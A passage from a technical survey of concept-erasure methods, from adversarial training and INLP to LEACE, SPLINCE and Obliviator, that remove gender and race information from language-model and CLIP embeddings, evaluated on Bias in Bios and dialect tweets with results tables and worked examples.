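| INLP | 68.5% | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

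Adversarial training greatly reduced expressed bias but barely reduced linear leakage from the hidden layer, while INLP did the reverse. Both results are possible because the sentiment classifier uses only a weighted sum of the hidden layer, so its predictions can depend less on dialect even if the layer still encodes it. Accuracy also rose, probably because the training data rewarded predicting sentiment from dialect, a shortcut that fails on balanced data.

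Most of the improvement came from adding an adversary. Compared with three adversaries trained without the diversity penalty, adding the penalty narrowed the happy-tweet gap by a further 3.6 points and made results vary less between runs. Han and colleagues partly attribute the remaining leakage to the frozen encoder and recommend fine-tuning it against the adversary. Freezing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the two trainable layers could have discarded the information.

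### Adversarial Scrubbing

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, did fine-tune the encoder. They put a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the two classifiers, and trained it together with BERT. They also changed what counts as success against the adversary. Gradient reversal rewards the encoder when the adversary is confidently wrong, which encourages the sign-swapping described above. Adversarial Scrubbing instead rewards uncertainty, by minimising

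L(c(x'), y) − λ₁ H(a(x')) + λ₂ δ(a(x')),

where H is the entropy of the adversary's predicted probabilities, highest when all groups look equally likely, and δ is the probability it gives to the correct group. In experiments with two groups, the δ term caused exactly the swapping problem: the adversary predicted the wrong group, and a new probe could still retrieve the right one. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore used δ only on a dataset with three gender labels.

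On the dialect tweets, fine-tuning BERT for sentiment without an adversary left race recoverable at 31.2 points above chance. Scrubbing reduced this to 8.2 points, and sentiment accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. For gender in the mention task, scrubbing reduced leakage from 18.5 points to 0.8 without reducing accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg's five adversaries had left less race leakage, at 4.8 points, though their encoder was weaker and leaked less to begin with.

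Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also proved that their method does not leak z if training starts from an embedding with no information about z, training converges, and the adversary is optimal. These conditions fail in practice, and Akbari and colleagues later found that nonlinear attackers could still partly recover the attributes. The method also protects only the scrubber's output. A probe on BERT's own vector, one step earlier in the same trained system, still recovered dialect with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 69.7, compared with 58.2 after the scrubber and 50 for guessing.

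### Adversarial removal in 2026

Researchers still use gradient reversal. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), for example, attaches a gender adversary to an image encoder. Users of a finished model can rarely apply the method because they do not control its training. The encoder also keeps what one task needs, so a new task may require retraining. Edwards and Storkey tried to avoid this by adding a term that rewards preserving the input in the embedding, but preserving more of it leaves more information from which to infer z.

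Fine-tuning methods that need less compute have made this approach practical for large language models. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise hospital stays, updating only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. During training, an adversary tried to predict the patient's recorded race from the model's final-layer vector for the last token of the prompt. Afterwards, new linear and nonlinear attackers predicted race from that vector at close to the chance level of 20% for five groups, and the summaries kept their quality. But race remained much more recoverable from the average of the vectors for all the prompt's tokens, which the adversary was not trained on, so a hospital that stored the averaged vector would get little benefit from the training. Leakage and summary quality also didn't improve steadily during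 training, so Liu and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by testing each on held-out patients.

Results for speech are weaker. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied gradient reversal to vectors that identify people by voice, using recordings of 11,209 speakers. This reduced the leakage of gender, which the original vectors encoded strongly and linearly, but had little effect on age and accent, which were encoded more weakly and mostly nonlinearly. In principle, though, an adversary should be able to remove nonlinear information. The system also became less accurate at telling speakers apart. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since pitch and timbre help distinguish individual voices but also differ between men and women.

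## Gender in biographies: linear projection from INLP to LEACE

Linear projection needs only the finished vectors, whereas adversarial training requires control over the encoder and gives no guarantee once training stops. Between 2020 and 2023, the method developed from repeated trial and error into a formula with an exact guarantee against linear attackers. Researchers tested most of these steps on one dataset, Bias in Bios.

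### The biographies and the true-positive gap

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name and a phrase such as "is a nurse". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The median biography is 72 words long. They inferred gender, recorded as male or female, from the pronouns. The task is to predict a person's occupation from the biography after removing the first sentence, which states it. The dataset probably became the standard test of erasure because it labels every biography with both gender (z) and occupation (y), and the two are correlated, as they are in real labour markets.

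It also came with a simple measure of expressed bias, the gap between an occupation's true positive rates for women and men. The true positive rate is the share of people in the occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. A classifier that used only which words occurred recognised 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see an even more male pool. Across occupations, the larger the share of women, the more the gap favoured them, with a correlation of 0.85.

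Names and pronouns caused part of this bias. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the gender of the pronouns, the predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies, or 12.2% with a classifier that used averaged word vectors. Deleting the gendered words narrowed the gaps without much effect on accuracy, but the correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

The test still differs from hiring, because the classifier predicts people's current occupations rather than whom to interview, and people with online biographies are not typical of the workforce.

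### INLP: delete what a classifier finds, then repeat

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. Where Bolukbasi and colleagues had started from hand-picked word pairs, INLP learns its directions from labelled examples:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict z from x, and call its weight vector w.
2. Replace every x with x − (w·x / w·w) w, which removes the component along w. The classifier now gives every vector the same score.
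3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no classifier beats the majority-class baseline.

The edited vectors lie in the nullspace of w, the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero. One round is rarely enough, because a new classifier can usually find another direction that partly predicts z. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so with two groups each round removes one dimension from the embedding.

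On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from pairs such as she/he lowered it only to 80.7%. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found in older edited embeddings also disappeared. But a small neural network still recovered the gender label with 85.0% accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so testing with it alone would have missed the remaining gender information.

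For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues instead trained the gender classifier in each round on a single, randomly chosen occupation. They did this because the true-positive gap compares women and men within an occupation, and gender may be recoverable among nurses even if it is not recoverable across the whole dataset. Afterwards they retrained the occupation classifier on the edited vectors. The gap in the table is the root mean square over the 28 occupations, so large gaps count for more and gaps in opposite directions do not cancel.

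| Representation of the biography | INLP rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Summed fastText vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With BERT, INLP roughly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470. With fastText vectors, the correlation fell to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted names and pronouns, which INLP left in the text, and reached only 0.71 with similar vectors.

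INLP reduces accuracy more when y and z are strongly correlated. On the dialect tweets, it lowered sentiment accuracy by one point, to 75%, when happy tweets were equally common in both dialects. When 80% of happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of sad tweets in the other, it reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from using dialect as a shortcut. But 67% is also well below the 75% in the balanced case, which suggests that INLP deleted information about sentiment too.

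### R-LACE: a contest between a projection and a predictor

INLP removes the direction that best predicts z, which is generally not the direction whose removal hurts prediction most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched for the latter with a method called R-LACE. It looks for

min over w, max over P, of the average loss of w·Px in predicting z,

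where P is an orthogonal projection that deletes k directions. The predictor adjusts w to lower the loss, and the projection changes to raise it. This resembles the adversarial training used on tweets, except that the only permitted edit is a projection, which limits the damage. Projection matrices are awkward to search over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore allows such averages and takes alternating gradient steps for w and P. If the predictor is a least-squares regression, no search is needed. Deleting the single direction Cov(x, z) is enough to make x useless to it.

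### LEACE: the smallest sufficient edit

That result for regression is close to the general answer. Belrose and colleagues had proved that an embedding is linearly guarded exactly when Cov(x', z) = 0. For a linear edit x' = Px + b, the constant b has no effect on the covariance, so

Cov(x', z) = P Cov(x, z).

The edit therefore guards z if and only if P maps Cov(x, z) to zero. With two groups, Cov(x, z) is a multiple of the difference between the group means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, so the condition is Pδ = 0.

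Many matrices satisfy this. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the one with the smallest expected squared change, E‖x' − x‖². Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each vector to the nearest point in the space perpendicular to δ. But the condition only requires P to send δ to zero. LEACE can make a smaller edit because the edited vectors don't have to lie in that space.

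Consider one coordinate of the embedding at a time. The edited coordinate must be a weighted sum of the original coordinates that is uncorrelated with z, and it should be as close as possible to the original. Finding it is easy if all coordinates of x have variance 1 and no correlation with each other, because two weighted sums are then uncorrelated exactly when their weight vectors are perpendicular. In that case, the best edit is an orthogonal projection. LEACE therefore transforms the data into that form, projects, and transforms it back:

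1. Whiten: subtract the overall mean μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of x.
2. Project: remove the component along Wδ.
3. Un-whiten: multiply by W⁻¹ and add μ back.

For two groups, the three steps reduce to one formula:

x' = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

The same formula also minimises every other squared distance that comes from an inner product, so users don't have to decide which directions matter most.

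Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, with an overall mean of zero and covariance matrix diag(4, 1). The groups are equally common, and their means differ by δ = (2, 1). The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, so whitening halves it, and the mean difference becomes (1, 1). After removing the component along (1, 1), LEACE doubles the first coordinate again. In matrix form, the whole edit is

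x' = Px, where P has rows (0.5, −1) and (−0.25, 0.5).

P maps the mean difference to (0.5 × 2 − 1, −0.25 × 2 + 0.5) = (0, 0), so the groups now have the same mean. It maps an individual vector such as (3, 1) to (0.5, −0.25).

The change to any vector is (0.5x₁ + x₂) times (1, 0.5). The first factor has variance 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2, and (1, 0.5) has squared length 1.25, so the expected squared change is 2.5. Orthogonal projection off δ, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues call mean projection, also equalises the means, but it removes the whole component along (2, 1), whose variance is (4 × 4 + 1 × 1)/5 = 3.4. LEACE's edited vectors lie along (2, −1), while orthogonal projection leaves vectors along (1, −2), so LEACE keeps more of the first coordinate, where most of the variation is.

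INLP would do much worse here. A least-squares classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, or (0.5, 1), and deleting that direction leaves a mean difference of (1.2, −0.6). A second round would have to delete the only remaining direction, so every embedding would become zero. With 768 dimensions, more of each embedding would remain, but the example shows that INLP can remove many dimensions when removing one well-chosen direction is enough. In their word-vector experiments, Haghighatkhah and colleagues got about as much linear protection from a single projection as from 35 rounds of INLP, and the single projection preserved more of each word's nearest neighbours.

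An example from Belrose and colleagues shows why LEACE can change embeddings less than orthogonal projection does. Let x₁ and z be independent coip flips with values −1 and +1, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ is correlated with z. Orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero, for an expected squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, the best estimate of x₂ that doesn't use z, which halves the expected squared change to 1.

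All these methods need z labels only for fitting. If every vector to be edited also has a label, the edit can be even smaller, because shifting each group's mean to the overall mean is enough. In the two-coordinate example above, this reduces the size of the edit from 2.5 to 1.25.

### LEACE on the biographies

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT vectors of the biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than always guessing the more common one. R-LACE came close with a similarly small edit but took around 100 times as long. INLP came close only by changing the vectors far more.

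The occupation classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.867 to 0.392. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, although gender was as well guarded as before.

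This is possible because the guarantee covers averages over the whole dataset. A linear score for "surgeon" must have the same average for all women as for all men, but its average can still differ between female surgeons and male surgeons. The predicted occupation also depends on which of 28 scores is highest, and taking the highest score is not a linear operation. INLP's training within single occupations addresses the differences within an occupation, as does a later variant of LEACE that takes occupation into account.

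### Concept scrubbing: erasing at every layer

Editing only the final vector leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so a language model could still use gender in those layers. If the edit is made at an earlier layer, later layers could reconstruct what it removed. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer.

Concept scrubbing works through the model from the first layer to the last, fitting each eraser to vectors that already reflect the earlier edits. The order matters because an edit at one layer changes the vectors at all later ones, so an eraser fitted to the unedited model would equalise the wrong class means. Belrose and colleagues say that the same procedure with INLP would damage so many useful features that the model's output would become gibberish.

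The LEACE paper tested scrubbing on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, not on gender. The table shows how well language models predicted ordinary text after scrubbing, in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is an orthogonal method that also gives linear guardedness, and the random control deletes the same number of directions at each layer, chosen at random.

| Model | No edit | Random control | LEACE | SAL |
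|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Deleting random directions did almost no harm, so the models seem to depend heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about the attribute, so the difference between their results measures avoidable damage. For LLaMA 7B, SAL did worse than a model that predicts each word-piece from its frequency alone, which scores 2.90.

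LEACE can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example with covariance diag(4, 1), LEACE turns (0.5, −1) into (1.25, −0.625), which is a quarter longer. When scrubbing applied LEACE over many layers, this growth made some models fail completely. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever the total variance would have increased. They also called for tests on narrower attributes and on behaviour, since worse text prediction does not show whether scrubbing removes a bias.

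### What the linear guarantee leaves open

LEACE equalises the group means only in its fitting sample, so they will differ slightly in new data. The difference matters more when the sample is small and the embedding has many dimensions. Suppose the embedding has 768 dimensions, both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, and the fitting sample has n people per group. After the edit, the true means still differ by a squared distance of about 2 × 767/n, measured in units of the variance within groups. The best possible linear attacker would then have an AUROC of about 0.81 if n is 1,000, and 0.53 if n is 100,000. An attacker would need plenty of new labelled data to reach these scores, but a small fitting sample still gives weak protection.

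The guarantee can also fail when a multiclass classifier is applied to the guarded vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this in theory with groups in opposite quadrants of a plane, and tested it in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* on BERT vectors of the biographies, guarded with R-LACE. They trained two classifiers together. The first assigned each biography to a category, and the second predicted gender from the category alone. With two categories, some gender information leaked on held-out biographies, which they attribute to R-LACE's imperfect generalisation. With four to eight categories, the two classifiers recovered gender almost perfectly.

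Those categories were built to reveal gender and did not correspond to occupations. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers in the ordinary way to tell two occupations apart, the predictions revealed much less about gender. The experiment therefore shows more about what a multiclass classifier can reveal than about what a typical one will.

When a linear classifier labels people as either "surgeon" or "not surgeon" and the data contain equal numbers of women and men, the shares of women and men labeled "surgeon" can differ by at most four percentage points if no linear rule predicts gender with more than 52% accuracy. With a larger gap, the surgeon classifier itself would predict gender with more than 52% accuracy. The bound depends on a limit on accuracy, which linear guardedness alone does not provide.

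### When removing gender removes occupation

INLP assumes that a gender classifier uses only features that represent gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can be false even under ideal conditions. Suppose one coordinate represents occupation and another gender, and the gender coordinate alone separates women from men without error. A classifier trained to leave the widest possible margin between the groups will still use the occupation coordinate if it helps to separate the cases nearest the boundary.

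Projecting off such a tilted direction mixes the two features. Suppose the gender classifier's weights on the occupation and gender features are (0.6, 0.8), and two people with the same occupation feature but opposite gender features have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2). After the projection, their vectors are (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). An occupation classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate gave both people the same prediction before the projection, but now gives them different ones. In this case, INLP has made a fair classifier unfair, and further rounds cannot restore the lost information.

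Kumar and colleagues found both kinds of damage in experiments on tweets, on pairs of sentences where one may contradict the other, and on synthetic data. The more strongly y and z were correlated, the more task information INLP removed, until the task classifier did no better than chance. When they started with a classifier that did not use z, INLP made it either use z or lose accuracy, however weak the correlation was. Adversarial training failed instead by leaving about as much of the unwanted feature as ordinary training did on most datasets.

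LEACE trains no probe, so it avoids the problem with margins. But if surgeons are mostly men, the difference between men's and women's mean embeddings includes some of the difference between surgeons and other people. For example, let x = (y, z), where y and z are each −1 or +1 and their correlation is 0.6. Then Cov(x, z) is (0.6, 1), and LEACE returns (y − 0.6z, 0). The covariance between the first coordinate and y falls from 1 to 0.64.

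SPLINCE, introduced as SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), is a response to this loss. It adds a second condition to LEACE's:

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the embeddings least. It preserves the whole vector Cov(x, y). *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that this is generally a stronger requirement than preserving the vector's length. In the example, SPLINCE returns (y − 0.6z)/0.64 times (1, 0.6), and the covariance of the first coordinate with y is 1 again.

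But the SPLINCE and LEACE outputs in this example contain exactly the same information, the quantity y − 0.6z at different scales. This is true in general, because both methods send the same directions to zero and differ only in where they place what remains. If a user retrains the final linear layer without any penalty on its weights, it can undo the difference, and the predictions will be identical. SPLINCE can change predictions in two situations:

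- The final layer stays frozen, as it usually does in a large language model because retraining is expensive. The old weights then read the edited vectors directly, so scale and direction matter.
- The user retrains the layer with regularisation, which penalises large weights. Information that needs large weights to recover then counts for less.

In the experiments on biographies, the task was to distinguish professors from other people, with regularised retraining. As the correlation between being male and being a professor strengthened in the training data, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL by a growing margin on a test set without that correlation. It also did better on the combination of gender and occupation with the worst results.

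Another test kept the final layers of three Llama models frozen while the models continued sentences about professions. A regression measured how much the odds of "he" over "she" depended on gender stereotype (as with "plumber") and on factual gender (as with "waitress"). A value of 1 means no effect on the odds.

| Model | Effect measured | Unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
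| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE increased the factual effect, so preserving the covariance does not leave behaviour unchanged. SPLINCE can also distort embeddings more than LEACE does, and it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. No theory yet predicts when it will help.

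### Edits that fail even the linear test

Some post-hoc methods don't stop a linear attacker. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) introduced selective feature imputation (SFID) for models such as CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space. SFID trains a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined, to predict z. It then overwrites the coordinates that the forest relies on most with their average over the cases where the forest's predictions were uncertain. It doesn't delete the coordinates because image generators need vectors of a fixed length.

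In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SFID on CLIP embeddings of face photographs by overwriting 100 of the 512 coordinates and training new linear probes. They also tested their own method, subspace projection debiasing (SPD), which finds directions with INLP, removes them, and adds the same vector back to every embedding to keep it in a typical range.

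| Attribute removed | Chance | Unedited | SFID | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (7 groups) | 14.3% | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Gender (2 groups) | 50.0% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Age (9 groups) | 11.1% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

SFID reduced the probes' accuracy by less than one point. A direction in the embedding space usually has small components in many coordinates. If the difference between two groups were spread evenly over 512 independent coordinates, overwriting 100 of them would still leave about 90% of the distance between the group means. Also, of the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting gender in one set of photographs, only 40 were among the top 100 in another, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

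Zhao and colleagues also argue that SFID damages other attributes, because the top 100 coordinates for different attributes overlap. The evidence is mixed. Gender shared 37 coordinates with race and 31 with age, but race and age shared only 20, the number expected by chance.

SPD with five directions removed much more of the target attribute and usually changed the accuracy for the other two by less than a point. Removing ten directions did more damage to the other attributes. For example, removing ten race directions reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 94.7% to 68.3%. Even with ten removed, every target attribute could still be predicted better than chance. For gender, removing the one direction between the two group means would be enough to stop linear attackers on the fitting data, but SPD, like INLP, removes the direction that a classifier happens to use. The failure of a single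 SPD direction therefore doesn't show that gender bias is spread over several, as Zhao and colleagues interpret it.

The two methods differed much less in the systems' outputs. Zhao and colleagues used gender-neutral captions as queries to search for photographs with one version of CLIP, then measured how far the gender balance of the top 100 results departed from that of the whole collection. This skew fell from 0.172 to 0.074 with SFID and to 0.070 with SPD, and the difference between the two methods was well within the variation between runs. SFID therefore removed more than half of the expressed bias in that search task, even though a linear probe could still predict gender from its face embeddings with 94% accuracy.

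## Gender in biographies again: erasers built against nonlinear attackers

Linear erasers give women's and men's embeddings the same mean, but other differences between the groups remain. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) used LEACE to remove gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or the safety of a response from the activations of 13 language models. A small neural network trained afterwards still recovered the attribute with an average accuracy almost 19 points above chance. Since 2022, researchers have developed erasers meant to stop such nonlinear attackers too. They most often test them on the biographies, where z is gender and y is occupation, and on the dialect tweets.

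### Linear erasure in a kernel space

One approach maps each embedding to a set of nonlinear features and then applies a linear eraser to those features. Kernels make this practical even with a huge number of features, because a kernel measures the similarity of two embeddings as the dot product of their feature vectors without computing each feature.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced SAL, which removes the directions in which the embedding covaries most with z, and a kernel version, kSAL. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) introduced a kernel version of R-LACE, which trains a projection against a linear predictor.

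Suppose again that x is −1 or +1 in group A and −3 or +3 in group B, with all four values equally common. Let the features be x and x². The group means are (0, 1) and (0, 9), so a linear eraser deletes the x² feature. No weighted sum of what remains reveals the group. But x is unchanged, so an attacker can square it and identify the group without error.

Richer kernels have the same weakness, because erasing in their feature space stops only attackers that are linear in those features. According to Akbari and colleagues, this would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* tested whether a single kernel could capture gender completely. The method stopped attackers that used the same kernel, but other nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender.

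FaRM and KRaM instead use rate-distortion theory, which measures how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision. More spread-out vectors take more bits. FaRM (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) trains a network to spread out the vectors within each group, so that women's and men's vectors fill the same space. KRaM is a kernel version from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023). *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that neither method is guaranteed to erase the concept perfectly or to preserve as much other information as possible.

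### HSIC: measuring any kind of dependence

Nonlinear guardedness requires x' and z to be independent, so training an eraser for it requires a measure of dependence that training can reduce. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is one such measure, which sums squared covariances between functions of x' and functions of z, including nonlinear ones. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if x' and z are independent.

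For n samples, let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of embeddings and L the same table for z. The usual estimate is

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n²,

where the matrix H subtracts averages. With two groups coded 0 and 1, and the product of two codes as the kernel for z, this becomes

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² (S_AA + S_BB − 2S_AB).

Here p is one group's share of the data, S_AA and S_BB are the average similarities within each group, and S_AB is the average similarity between them. In the example above, the Gaussian kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2) gives 0.57 within group A, 0.50 within group B and 0.07 between the groups. HSIC is therefore about 0.06, although the covariance between x and z is zero.

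### How Obliviator works

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, reduces HSIC between z and the edited embedding itself. This avoids the weakness of kSAL, because the kernel checks the vectors that an attacker would actually receive. The method works in rounds:

1. Train a small network to turn its input, x_in, into an output x' that minimises HSIC(x', z) − τ₁ HSIC(x', x) − τ₂ HSIC(x', x_in) − τ₃ HSIC(x', y). The original embedding is x, and the weights τ set how much each kind of information counts.
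2. Keep the network fixed. Among the functions of x' that have no covariance with z, find those that covary most with x, x_in and y. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no further training.
3. Use the values of those functions as the next round's input, and repeat until attackers do about as well as chance.

An unsupervised version omits the terms with y, so it needs no task labels. The terms with x and x_in are useful even when y is available, because HSIC sums many kinds of dependence into one number and training can lose the weaker ones. The second step makes the surviving task information more prominent before the next network trains. When Akbari and colleagues tried a single network without these rounds, erasure stalled before gender prediction fell to chance, whether the network had one hidden layer or four.

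Removing the last few points of leakage takes most of the time. With frozen BERT vectors and no occupation labels, erasing gender took about eight minutes, two thirds of it spent reducing the attackers' accuracy from 60% to chance. With fine-tuned BERT it took 73 minutes, 97% of it spent reducing accuracy from 63% to chance.

### What earlier methods left behind

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with INLP, kSAL, FaRM, KRaM and Adversarial Scrubbing. They used BERT both frozen and fine-tuned to predict y. For each edited embedding, they trained ten nonlinear attackers and reported the highest accuracy among them. The attackers were three neural networks and seven support vector machines, which are classifiers that can draw curved boundaries between groups. The table shows how far above chance the attackers' accuracy remained with the best earlier method.

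| Dataset and attribute | Fine-tuned BERT, erasure with task labels | Frozen BERT, erasure without task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect tweets, mention task: race | 12 points | 12 points |
| Dialect tweets, sentiment task: race | 13 points | 9 points |
| Bias in Bios: gender | 14 points | 8 points |

Obliviator reduced the attackers to about chance in all six cases. Adversarial Scrubbing was one of the earlier methods in the fine-tuned comparison, so it must have leaked at least 12, 13 and 14 points. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had measured only 8.2 points of race leakage on the sentiment task. Stronger attackers probably explain much of the difference, but the experiments may have differed in other ways.

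Training the language model itself against an adversary was therefore not enough to hide race or gender from strong attackers. But the table does not show that fine-tuning makes erasure harder, because the two columns also differ in whether the erasers used task labels, and the best earlier method may differ between them. The comparison also does not cover fine-tuning meant to change biased outputs rather than hide the attribute.

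### The cost in occupation accuracy

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when z and y are correlated. Suppose surgeons and nurses are equally common, 80% of surgeons are men and 80% of nurses are women. If predictions are independent of gender, the classifier must label the same share of men and women as surgeons. If that share is 50%, then of every 100 men, at most 50 of the 80 surgeons and all 20 nurses can be labelled correctly, for an accuracy of 70%. The same limit applies to women, and no other share gives higher overall accuracy, so accuracy cannot exceed 70% however good the embedding is.

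The loss of occupation accuracy also depends on the language model. Akbari and colleagues found that, as gender prediction approached chance, the loss was about as large with GPT-2 as with BERT, but smaller with Llama-3.2-1B. It was only mild with DeepSeek-LLM-7B and occupation labels. They attribute this to more capable models encoding gender and occupation more separately. They suggest that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link. The example with surgeons and nurses shows that this can only be a partial explanation.

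*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compares Obliviator with the paper's own method, a conditional autoencoder described below. The table gives approximate occupation accuracy at similar levels of gender leakage. Always guessing "male" would give the correct gender 53.7% of the time. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions without and with occupation labels.

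| Language model | Gender accuracy of attackers | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Before erasure, occupation accuracy was 80.5% with BERT, 84.8% with DeepSeek and 83.4% with Llama. The results after erasure only partly support the claim that erasure loses less accuracy with more capable models. The better version of Obliviator kept more accuracy with DeepSeek than with BERT, but the worse version kept less. The Llama figures are hard to compare with the others because gender remained more recoverable from Llama's embeddings.

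Erasure does much more harm when the sample is skewed. Akbari and colleagues used DeepMoji vectors of the dialect tweets and varied the share of happy tweets written in one dialect and of sad tweets written in the other. They ran Obliviator until attackers' accuracy at predicting race fell to 55%. The gap in the table is the root mean square difference in true positive rates between the dialects.

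| Share of happy tweets in one dialect | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy, unedited | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Sentiment accuracy, after erasure | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |
| Gap, unedited | 0.136 | 0.241 | 0.321 | 0.382 |
| Gap, after erasure | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by less than one point with a balanced sample, but by almost 15 points with the most skewed sample, leaving sentiment predictions not much better than guessing. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the embedding are related in the wider population.

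Erasure reduced expressed bias. The gap was about 0.09 to 0.1 after erasure at every level of skew. On the biographies, it fell from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 with DeepSeek. It didn't reach zero, but even perfect independence would not guarantee that.

### LEOPARD: a projection that matches distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, kept the simple form of a projection but chose its directions with a nonlinear criterion. Their method, LEOPARD, computes

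x' = UUᵀx,

where the r columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, so x' keeps r dimensions. Training adjusts U to minimise S_AA + S_BB − 2S_AB for the edited vectors. This quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is zero only if both groups have the same distribution. With two groups, it equals HSIC up to a constant factor.

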